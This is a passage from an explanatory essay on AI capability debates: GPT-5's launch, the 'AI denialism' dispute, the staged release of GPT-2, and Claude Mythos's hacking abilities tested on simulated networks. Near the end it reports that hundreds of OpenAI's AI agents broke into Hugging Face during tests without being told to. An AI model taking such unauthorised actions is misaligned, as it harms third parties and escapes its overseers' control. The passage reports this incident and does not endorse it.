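Real models don't behave this neatly, as Sinha and colleagues found with a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of common words, each with a number assigned to it, then gave it words from the list and asked for a running total. In the first round, the models had to answer without any working, and the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was getting the total wrong more than half the time within fifteen turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the earlier totals, the models made more mistakes of their own, though reasoning models mostly avoided this effect. When the researchers asked for as many steps as possible in one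 go, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

Slips in carrying out a plan can explain much of the trouble with the Tower of Hanoi, but they don't explain well why a model goes wrong around the fourth move of an eleven-move River Crossing. It is also debatable whether following a procedure without slips is separate from reasoning, since most people would hesitate to hire a bookkeeper who understood addition but lost track after fifteen entries.

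In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues still found sudden collapses in performance on nine kinds of puzzle, with newer models that included GPT-5 Pro (*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*). They expected genuine reasoning to get worse gradually as puzzles grew, and took a sudden drop as a sign of shallow pattern-matching. Yet they also note that the formula they give, pᵗ, produces a sharp collapse. A sudden drop alone therefore can't show whether a model fails to reason or reasons with occasional slips.

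### The launch of GPT-5

People had been waiting for GPT-5 since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and OpenAI had postponed it more than once. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, and the launch went badly. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* cites misleading graphs, usage limits, and the sudden withdrawal of older models that many people relied on.

GPT-5 was also awkwardly designed. It combined a quick model with a slower reasoning model (AI Safety Newsletter, *OpenAI Releases GPT-5*), and an automatic switcher chose which one answered. The switcher malfunctioned at launch. Two days later, Willison (2025) reposted a complaint by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, that people who ask "GPT-5" a question sometimes get the best AI available and "sometimes get one of the worst".

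*GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported that the model set a new record at its highest level of effort but scored close to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released that April, at its lowest. The highest setting used 23 times as many tokens as the lowest. Two people could honestly disagree about GPT-5 because, at different settings, they had in effect used different models.

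Within days, commentators were asking whether progress had stopped. In The Conversation (2025), an academic suggested that GPT-5 might mark the end of ever more complicated models. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, contrasted the disappointment with the "increasingly bombastic rhetoric" of AI executives, such as Dario Amodei's prediction that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, was more measured, judging the model a small step in intelligence and roughly level with its rivals on difficult science questions. He noted that its gain on a hard mathematics test matched the existing trend.

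### Small step or large

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* lists GPT-5 at 150 and o3-pro, which OpenAI released in June 2025, at 147. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-4 at 125.8, and its 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, lists Astra at 167. Epoch's figures change slightly between editions.

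| Model | Released | Score | Compared with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 24.2 lower |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147 | 3 lower |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 17 higher |

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored three points higher than o3-pro and 24 points higher than GPT-4. Someone who had been paying for o3-pro could fairly say that little had changed, while someone who remembered GPT-4 could fairly say that a great deal had. The name "GPT-5" led people to compare it with GPT-4, even though their experience of using it was closer to that of someone upgrading from o3-pro.

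The three-point step was small mainly because it came after only two months. At that rate, the gain would be about 18 points a year, compared with an average of about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A three-point difference between rounded figures is too small to establish the rate of progress, but it doesn't show a slowdown.

Epoch AI also compared the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic gains in both. It used different tests for each jump, choosing those that people cared about at the time, so the results can't show which jump was bigger.

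Later results went against the idea of a plateau. GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models when it came out, but later fell to 71st of 242. It scored 22 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and the best score has since reached 100 per cent. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* called the stalling story an example of "expectations shaping reality", which was fair. It was reasonable to ask in August 2025 whether progress had stalled, but one badly managed launch was weak evidence that it had.

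### Rosenberg's accusation

Louis Rosenberg, who runs Unanimous AI, replied to the pessimists in "The rise of AI denialism", which Big Think published in late 2025. He complained that pundits and influencers had spent months saying that AI had hit a wall, that its output was "slop" and that the boom was a financial bubble. He called this view "both absurd and dangerous".

Most of his evidence was about what AI could do. He pointed to Google's Gemini 3, released that November, and said that GPT-5 had beaten every human team at the finals of an international university programming contest. He also cited a survey from 2019 and 2020 in which computer scientists gave AI a 75 per cent chance of being able to write simple, readable sorting programs by 2033, which it could do many years before that date.

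Rosenberg explained the disbelief as denial, the first stage of grief. In his view, people can't bear the thought of losing "cognitive supremacy" to machines, so they insist that creativity and emotional intelligence will always belong to humans. He thinks they have no proof. Emotional intelligence may even be a weakness, he argues, since an AI agent with a friendly artificial face could read our expressions while we learned nothing from its own. He expects such agents to be everywhere soon and wants people to prepare, which they won't do if they think AI is a fad.

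Rosenberg's case against the word "slop" is reasonable for programming, but his conclusion that AI is not a bubble because it is real doesn't follow. In a bubble, the price of an investment is due to fall, even if the technology behind it is real. Internet shares crashed in 2000 and the internet kept working. In a second version for VentureBeat, he added a Deloitte survey in which 85 per cent of organisations had raised their spending on AI in 2025, but investment would rise in a bubble too.

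Richard Stevens, a lawyer at the Discovery Institute, objected to the label in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026). The institute promotes intelligent design, and the site is committed to the idea that humans are exceptional, so he isn't a neutral judge. But he noticed that Rosenberg quotes no denialist by name. He also distinguished denialism, the systematic rejection of established facts, from denial, an ordinary reaction to bad news. Rosenberg accuses people of denialism, but his psychological account describes denial. By Stevens's standard, "AI systems never improve" would be denialism, while most criticism of AI is about its faults in practice.

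### Bender's refusal

Bender (2026) answered Rosenberg and Mollick on 13 January in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*. Mollick had said on a podcast that critics were calling AI a scam that would go away and so were missing from the discussion about limiting its harms. Bender pointed out that she and Alex Hanna had written a book about those harms, *The AI Con*. In her view, they were part of the discussion but had declined to hold it on the industry's terms.

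She rejects several assumptions she attributes to both men, including that AI is inevitable and that there is such a thing as "AI". Her article *Artificial Intelligence*, from the same week, argues that the term doesn't pick out a coherent set of technologies, and traces how people have used it to allocate resources. She would rather talk about who owns the systems, whose work went into them and what they do to workers. Her examples of resistance are people organising against huge data centres, unions fighting technology imposed on their members, and teachers helping students see through marketing.

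Mollick had asked critics to run the most demanding tests they could and to try hard to make AI succeed before dismissing it. Bender refused, saying it wasn't her job to do the companies' testing for them.

Bender is entitled to spend her time as she likes, but outside testing often works against the companies. The sepsis program that Narayanan and Kapoor describe looked good until people other than its developer checked it. Bender also says that she helps people make decisions by explaining how these systems work, and such advice depends on knowing what the systems can currently do. When she and Hanna compared chatbots to Magic 8 Balls in 2023, they made a false claim about what chatbots could do.

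### Ability and ownership

If a translation agency replaced half its staff with a language model, Rosenberg would want to know whether the translations were good. Bender would ask who made the decision, whether the translators had any say, and whether anyone had paid for the texts used to train the model. The quality of the translations wouldn't settle whether the process was fair, or vice versa.

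This is why Rosenberg and Bender don't answer each other's arguments. Rosenberg treats opposition to AI as a mistaken belief about its power and offers test results to correct it. Bender treats talk of AI's power as an attempt to make the industry's plans seem unavoidable. Even if he is right about how well models do in programming contests, she could still be right to oppose data centres.

Rosenberg and Bender do disagree directly about inevitability. Rosenberg writes that "like it or not" we will soon live among AI agents with artificial faces. Whether that forecast comes true depends partly on what people do. If towns refuse data centres and unions negotiate limits, the agents will arrive more slowly or in fewer places. Bender's activists are trying to change the outcome Rosenberg treats as settled. Calling this denial is a mistake, just as it would be wrong to say that someone campaigning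 against a motorway doesn't believe in cars. But local resistance has limited reach, because a ban in one place won't stop a company from training a more capable model in another.

### Why people might underrate AI

Some people do reject good evidence of what AI can do. Four explanations are common, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

The best-supported explanation is that many people have used only weaker products. Measurements by Artificial Analysis show that GPT-5 on its lowest setting performed about as well as GPT-4.1, so someone using that setting could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had made almost no progress since April. The measurements don't show how many people drew that conclusion. Published research can also lag behind the best models. The Apple team mostly tested models from early 2025, and OpenAI had released a stronger one, o3, by the time their paper appeared.

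Another explanation is that the largest gains have been in areas where most people can't see them. Few people can judge a proof in advanced mathematics or need a chatbot to add up 2,000 numbers. A model that goes from failing such tasks to completing them will seem unchanged to someone who wants a recipe or a polite email. This would explain why GPT-5 got a cool reception even as test scores rose, but the bungled launch would explain it equally well.

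Dislike of AI is a plausible cause of disbelief in its abilities, but there is little direct evidence for this. An illustrator who has lost commissions may not want to hear that AI's pictures are good. People who favour this explanation mostly rely on hostile comments they have read online. These show that dislike and disbelief often occur together, but not which came first. Someone may dislike chatbots because one gave him bad advice. A fair experiment would ask people to predict a model's scores on particular tasks, then compare their predictions with the real scores. It should include enthusiasts, who may overestimate the model by just as much as others underestimate it.

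The oldest explanation for denial is fear. In his 1950 paper, Turing described one objection to the idea of thinking machines as "heads in the sand", the hope that machines can't think because the consequences would be too dreadful. He expected to find it among intellectual people, who value thinking most and like to believe it makes humans superior. He didn't consider the objection worth refuting and suggested that people who held it needed consolation.

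Rosenberg's account of grief is much the same idea, and neither man tested it. It is also hard to test, because anyone who disagrees with Rosenberg can be told that he is in denial. Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* uses the same stages but calls them a typology, not a diagnosis, which is wiser. It also describes critics who claim in the same sentence that AI isn't real and that somebody must stop it at all costs. Even a correct account of someone's fear would not show whether his claim about AI was true.

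Distrust of the companies selling AI belongs with these four. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with misleading graphs, and people have had good reason to discount launch claims since the Perceptron. Anyone who discounts every claim will miss the true ones, but this mistake is understandable, and the companies helped cause it.

### Forecasts, programs and earnings

Those who say that sceptics underrate AI can point to the record of expert predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI specialists and experienced forecasters what they expect. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert had substantially underestimated progress. This is better evidence than Rosenberg's survey, which concerned a single task. Someone who gives a 75 per cent chance of something happening by 2033 has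 allowed for it happening much sooner, so its early arrival doesn't prove the forecast wrong. When results exceed expectations on many questions, bad luck becomes a less likely explanation.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from the economy. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI had raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding as before.

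Several things could cause this. People still have to decide what to build and check that it works, and writing code faster doesn't speed up either task much. Some of the extra code may be worthless. The flat downloads suggest that users had no great need for more software. Any of these could be true even if the model writes good programs, just as early electric motors worked well in factories that gained little from them.

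McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, shows a similar pattern among companies. Of firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent. That figure counts tiny and enormous gains alike, so the total benefit could have grown without changing it. The figure is also self-reported. Still, anyone who expected more agents to mean visibly more firms with higher earnings would have been disappointed.

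These findings support doubts about how quickly AI will pay off, but not the claim that models can't do the work in the tests. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk treats both as forms of denialism in the press, along with articles that portray chatbots as incapable of basic tasks. Grouping them together is unfair to the economic doubters, who have data to support their view. Enthusiasts are also wrong to present a record benchmark score as if it were a gain in national income.

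### Disbelief and the judgement of risk

Warnings about loss of control assume that AI will become very capable. Let a be the probability that AI becomes able to overpower humanity, and h the probability that it would do so if it could. The risk is then

a × h

Suppose two people agree that h is 10 per cent. If one puts a at 80 per cent, she faces a risk of 8 per cent. If the other puts a at 5 per cent, he faces a risk of 0.5 per cent, one-sixteenth of hers, although they agree about how a powerful machine would behave. Telling him more about badly specified goals won't change his mind much, because his doubt is about a. The same applies to Rosenberg's worry about manipulation, since someone who thinks a machine can't hold a conversation won't prepare for a persuasive one.

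Doubting AI's abilities doesn't make every risk seem smaller, however, because some risks come from AI's weakness. A hospital that buys a poor diagnostic program is in danger because the program is weak, and the people most aware of this are often those with the lowest opinion of AI. Bender has a low opinion of chatbots and is very concerned about their effects. Someone who doubts AI's abilities is therefore not necessarily relaxed about it, and convincing him of its power would not necessarily make him more worried overall, since he might worry less about misdiagnosis and more about losing control of AI.

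People also discover what a system can't do by doubting its abilities. The Apple team named the models and puzzles, published their method, and withdrew the parts that critics showed to be faulty. Their broader conclusion may be too strong, but people in denial don't usually withdraw their own evidence.

Claims about what AI can't do also need a date. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In August 2025 GPT-5 solved 10 per cent of them and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, solved 16 per cent, so a sceptic who said that leading models failed most of these puzzles was correct. According to Epoch, the best score is now 96 per cent. A sceptic who still makes the same claim may only be out of date, but one who has seen the new score and rejects it without finding anything wrong with the test is in denial.

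## Two models withheld as too dangerous, GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

People who distrust AI companies' launch claims often distrust their warnings too. A company that calls its new model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. OpenAI faced this suspicion in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version. Anthropic faced it in April 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at breaking into computers to sell to the public.

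Some of the same people took part both times. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later helped found Anthropic.

### GPT-2 and its staged release

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable weights. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening in a matching style. Its best-known sample was a story about English-speaking unicorns. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern describes being "pretty shocked" by the story. The intern had earlier searched the output of a 2016 dialogue system for a single plausible-sounding sentence.

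OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released a smaller version that MIT Technology Review put at 8 per cent of the full size.

OpenAI was fairly candid about GPT-2's limits in its announcement. Getting a good sample usually took a few tries, and even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half the attempts were reasonable. The model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It also admitted that other researchers could build the same thing, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

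OpenAI did not call GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" in its announcement. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* attributes the phrase to a flurry of media coverage and reprints some of the mockery from Reddit. Other critics accused OpenAI of wanting publicity.

The more careful critics disagreed about whether OpenAI should release GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, mainly because that side had received little serious attention, and did not claim to settle the question. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* rejected the comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

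The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have released GPT-2, but objected that the company had hinted at dangers without backing them up. This was the best of the criticisms, because outsiders could not check whether the full version would write convincing propaganda. They had only a much weaker model and samples that OpenAI had chosen by hand.

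### What OpenAI reported about misuse

OpenAI released successively larger versions of GPT-2, with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It looked for signs of harm after each release before deciding on the next.

In August OpenAI reported research from Cornell University in which 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. The researchers had a person select from the model's attempts, because a propagandist would do the same, so the study measured a person and a program working together. Withholding GPT-2 was becoming pointless, because by then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large.

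The November results were mixed. Readers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI said this made it more willing to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company thought too unreliable to use alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing, 500 of every 10,000 people who wrote their own text would have it labelled as machine-written.

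OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing but found no sign of anyone using it for either, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

For nearly all of those nine months the public had only the smaller versions of GPT-2, so the lack of misuse doesn't show that the warning was foolish or that the full model would have been harmless in February. It also doesn't show that the delay prevented any misuse. OpenAI had described GPT-2's abilities accurately on the whole. Its fear of large-scale abuse was a forecast, and by November nobody had good evidence that the forecast was coming true.

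### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that could let an intruder in or cause damage, and exploiting it means turning it into a working attack.

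Anthropic said that within a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers had already fixed both.

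For many of the other vulnerabilities, which were still open to attack, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, in effect committing itself to claims that outsiders couldn't check yet. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has changed it.

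Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It did not plan to make the model generally available, but hoped eventually to sell equally capable models with better safeguards.

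These claims were easier to check than the fears about GPT-2. Whether propaganda will persuade people is a difficult question in social science, but a maintainer can usually confirm that a flaw exists. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), from 22 May, gave some early figures for open-source software, whose code anyone may read:

| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Mythos estimated to be of high or critical severity | 6,202 |
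| Assessed so far, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |

The assessors judged about 91 per cent of the findings they checked to be genuine. But 38 per cent were either false alarms or less serious than the model had estimated, so Anthropic's larger totals should be adjusted downward. Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and the public had no evidence for most of these beyond the companies' statements.

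The same update contains a good argument for restricting access. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Releasing the model to everyone then would have let attackers look for the same flaws while most were still unfixed.

### The objections

Altman, whose company was building a rival product, called Anthropic's announcement "fear-based marketing". Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security writer with no model to sell, called it "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. He said it had worked, with reporters "breathlessly repeating" Anthropic's talking points.

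But Schneier still thought the danger was real. In the same post he wrote that the new models could turn vulnerabilities into effective attacks without human help, and that everyone who was panicking was right about the problem, though perhaps not about its timing. He was harsher in an interview with The Tech Report, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, where he said the evidence so far suggested that Mythos might not be a step change. The two positions are compatible, because a seller can exaggerate how far its model stands out from competing models while all of them are becoming dangerous.

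Gary Marcus, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, made three more specific complaints in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He first objected that Anthropic had run a demonstration with "sandboxing" turned off. A sandbox is a barrier that keeps a compromised program away from the rest of the computer, and real users have it switched on.

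Anthropic's own figures for the Firefox web browser support him. In a test that left out some of the browser's normal defences, Mythos fully succeeded 72 per cent of the time, nearly always by using the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers have since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the success rate fell to 4.4 per cent. A newspaper reader who saw only the first figure would have badly misjudged how safe it was to use a browser.

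Marcus also complained that smaller models, which anyone can download, could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did. Schneier reported that the security company Aisle had replicated Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper models. Marcus was more careful, specifying that Aisle had done so "in a simplified preparation". Recognising a flaw in a piece of code that someone has already selected is much easier than finding it in a program with millions of lines, and building an attack then takes much more work. The replication therefore shows that part of Mythos's ability was already widespread, but it didn't test the most worrying part.

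Marcus also thought Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. Newport judged it similarly in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, calling a gain of sixteen percentage points on one security test "solid incremental progress". But percentage points can understate such a gain, because a model that goes from 67 to 83 per cent has cut its failures by roughly half.

There was also a dispute about the wider trend. *Claude Mythos #3*, a survey of the reactions by the blogger Zvi, relays the technology writer Ramez Naam's claim that Mythos was well above Anthropic's own trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but only because Anthropic had been behind OpenAI and had now edged ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether Naam's analysis, which compared Mythos with other models, was meaningful.

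"To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," Marcus wrote, but he thought the demonstration had proved that better regulation and technical defences were necessary. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, found the security risks credible and considered the restriction a reasonable trade-off, though it meant that he couldn't use the model himself.

### The simulated network attack

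The British government's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the institute's job was to measure what the model could do, not to judge Anthropic's motives. The institute had run the same kinds of security tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos fairly with earlier ones.

The most demanding of these tests used simulated computer networks. One, called "The Last Ones", represents a company's network and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it, and no model had ever done so.

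The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos finished 3 of its 10 attempts in April. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Around the end of that month, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added further results in May, including some for a newer version of Mythos.

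| Model | Reported | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | around the end of April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would finish two or fewer of ten attempts 38 per cent of the time, so a difference between two and three successes isn't meaningful. Even six successes against three could be luck. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and finished nine in total, a given model would have finished at least six of the nine about 19 per cent of the time.

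However, the newer Mythos finished the institute's second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever finished it.

These results partly support the claim of danger. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, and many real organisations have networks like that. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system, so the tests don't justify headlines about power grids.

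The results give much less support to the idea that no other model could match Mythos. Within about a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done what only Mythos had done before, and OpenAI was selling it to the public with guardrails. On the institute's expert-level tasks, which test single skills, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos 68.6 per cent (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

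Mythos and GPT-5.5 were also part of a rapid general improvement. In February the institute had estimated that the length of security tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models far exceeded that rate, and the institute didn't know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Anthropic wrote in its April announcement that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread, and gave this as the reason for repairing software quickly. In May it predicted that many companies would soon have equally capable models. A rival's success therefore counts against the more excitable press coverage and confirms Anthropic's forecast.

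### How far ahead Mythos was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) is the fullest independent attempt to separate the hype from the evidence. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. This doesn't contradict Naam, since a model can be exceptional at one kind of work but unremarkable overall.

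Epoch also explained why informed people had disagreed about whether Mythos was better than GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the partners received a considerably stronger one on 7 April. Sceptics who cited the early scores reported them correctly, but those scores were for the weaker version. Several of the tests were also too easy by then to show which of the leading models was better.

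The index mostly measures how well a model turns known flaws into attacks, and Epoch found a large advance in that. It was less sure of an advance in finding flaws. Across 21 major organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. A better model could have caused the rise, but so could $100 million of free use, because a weaker model would also find more flaws if people ran it for longer.

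The results from Firefox and curl show how much depends on the state of the code before Mythos checks it. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI programs. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

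Epoch concluded that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that releasing it widely would probably force everyone to fix software much faster. It also noted sceptics' reply that GPT-5.5 was already public and no catastrophe had followed. That is a fair point against predictions of immediate disaster, but OpenAI had restricted the public version, so we can't tell from its record what would happen without those restrictions. OpenAI's 2019 finding about GPT-2 had the same weakness.

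### Whether fear sells

The argument that fear sells has some force. A frightening announcement gets free coverage and advertises the product's strength, and restricting access makes customers feel they are missing something. Anthropic's free credits also introduced Mythos to some of the richest companies in the world, which would later have to pay for it. A company could also use a safety warning to hide the fact that a product wasn't ready.

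But warning people is an expensive way to advertise. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, at least for a time, and told every potential customer the model could do serious harm. Warnings may also invite government controls. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that by June, export controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI's comparable tool went ahead. This doesn't prove Anthropic was sincere, because it may have misjudged the consequences.

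The critics also had commercial interests. Altman was about to launch a competing product. Aisle's business would suffer if only the largest and most expensive models could do security work. Anyone who dismisses Anthropic's warning because of the company's motive would, to be consistent, have to dismiss Altman's criticism and Aisle's replication too, and so lose a good deal of useful evidence.

An honest company with a dangerous model might publish the same announcement as a cynical company with a harmless one. A warning is therefore evidence of danger only to the extent that a company would be more likely to issue it if the danger were real.

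Suppose that before hearing anything you think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. Sellers warn about 90 per cent of dangerous models. They also warn about 60 per cent of harmless ones, because the publicity is worth having. The probability that a model is dangerous, given a warning, is

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27 per cent

Now suppose an independent laboratory tests the model. Its test gives a positive result for 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Starting from 27 per cent, a positive result raises the probability to about 77 per cent. The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary models:

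| | Dangerous | Harmless | Proportion dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The seller warns | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| The seller warns and the test is positive | 162 | 48 | 77% |

The warning has little effect on the probability because it is only one and a half times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not. The positive test result is nine times as likely, so it changes the probability far more. If the test had been negative, 18 dangerous and 432 harmless models would remain, and the probability of danger would fall to 4 per cent despite the seller's warning.

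Even a completely cynical seller's warning is no reason to feel safe. If companies warned about 90 per cent of dangerous models and 90 per cent of harmless ones, a warning would leave your estimate at 20 per cent. A positive test would then raise it to 69 per cent. A warning would lower your estimate only if sellers warned about harmless models more often than dangerous ones, which few critics claim.

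All these percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. In the example, a model is either dangerous or not, whereas the British tests measured one ability under easy conditions. The example also depends on the test's errors being unrelated to the seller. The institute needed Anthropic to give it access to Mythos, but it had designed the simulated network itself and used it on other companies' models, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have arranged the result.

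A commercial motive is a good reason to give a warning less weight and look for independent evidence, but it can't show that the warning is false. In 2019 people had little except OpenAI's word about the full GPT-2, so it was reasonable to remain doubtful. In 2026 the institute's results were available within weeks, and anyone who still talked only about Anthropic's motives was ignoring better evidence.

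### OpenAI's own restrictions

One week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) reported that only verified professionals could use it. On 30 April Altman said that the more capable GPT-5.5-Cyber would go first to "critical cyber defenders". AIChief's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* contrasted this restriction with OpenAI's earlier criticism of Anthropic.

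Anthropic had limited access to a few dozen chosen organisations, whereas OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also sold the public an ordinary version of each model with stricter guardrails. Altman could consistently argue that Anthropic had given access to too few organisations, but he could no longer easily claim that restricting such a tool was merely a way to frighten people into buying it.

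OpenAI's decision isn't conclusive evidence of danger, because a company might copy a rival's successful publicity. Schneier suspected a similar motive when he wrote that OpenAI was probably annoyed by the attention Mythos had received. But OpenAI continued to restrict access to its models. In August it gave GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders, days after delaying its next model, Astra, over hacking abilities it discovered in safety testing (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)).

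Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's arrangement. From 1 September the public could use Claude Fable 5.1. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, from the unofficial guide mythos.one, describes it as the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1, but with stronger safeguards. On 6 October Anthropic let security teams apply for three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer safeguards.

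## The Hugging Face break-in and the alarm of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest models because they feared what outsiders would do with them. But in July 2026, while OpenAI was running its own tests of how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, hundreds of those agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, even though no person had told them to attack it.

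The intruders reached five customer datasets but did not affect Hugging Face's models or software packages, according to NBC News, as relayed by the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng in *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. By September, people were citing the break-in as a sign that AI might kill everyone.

### What the agents were trying to do

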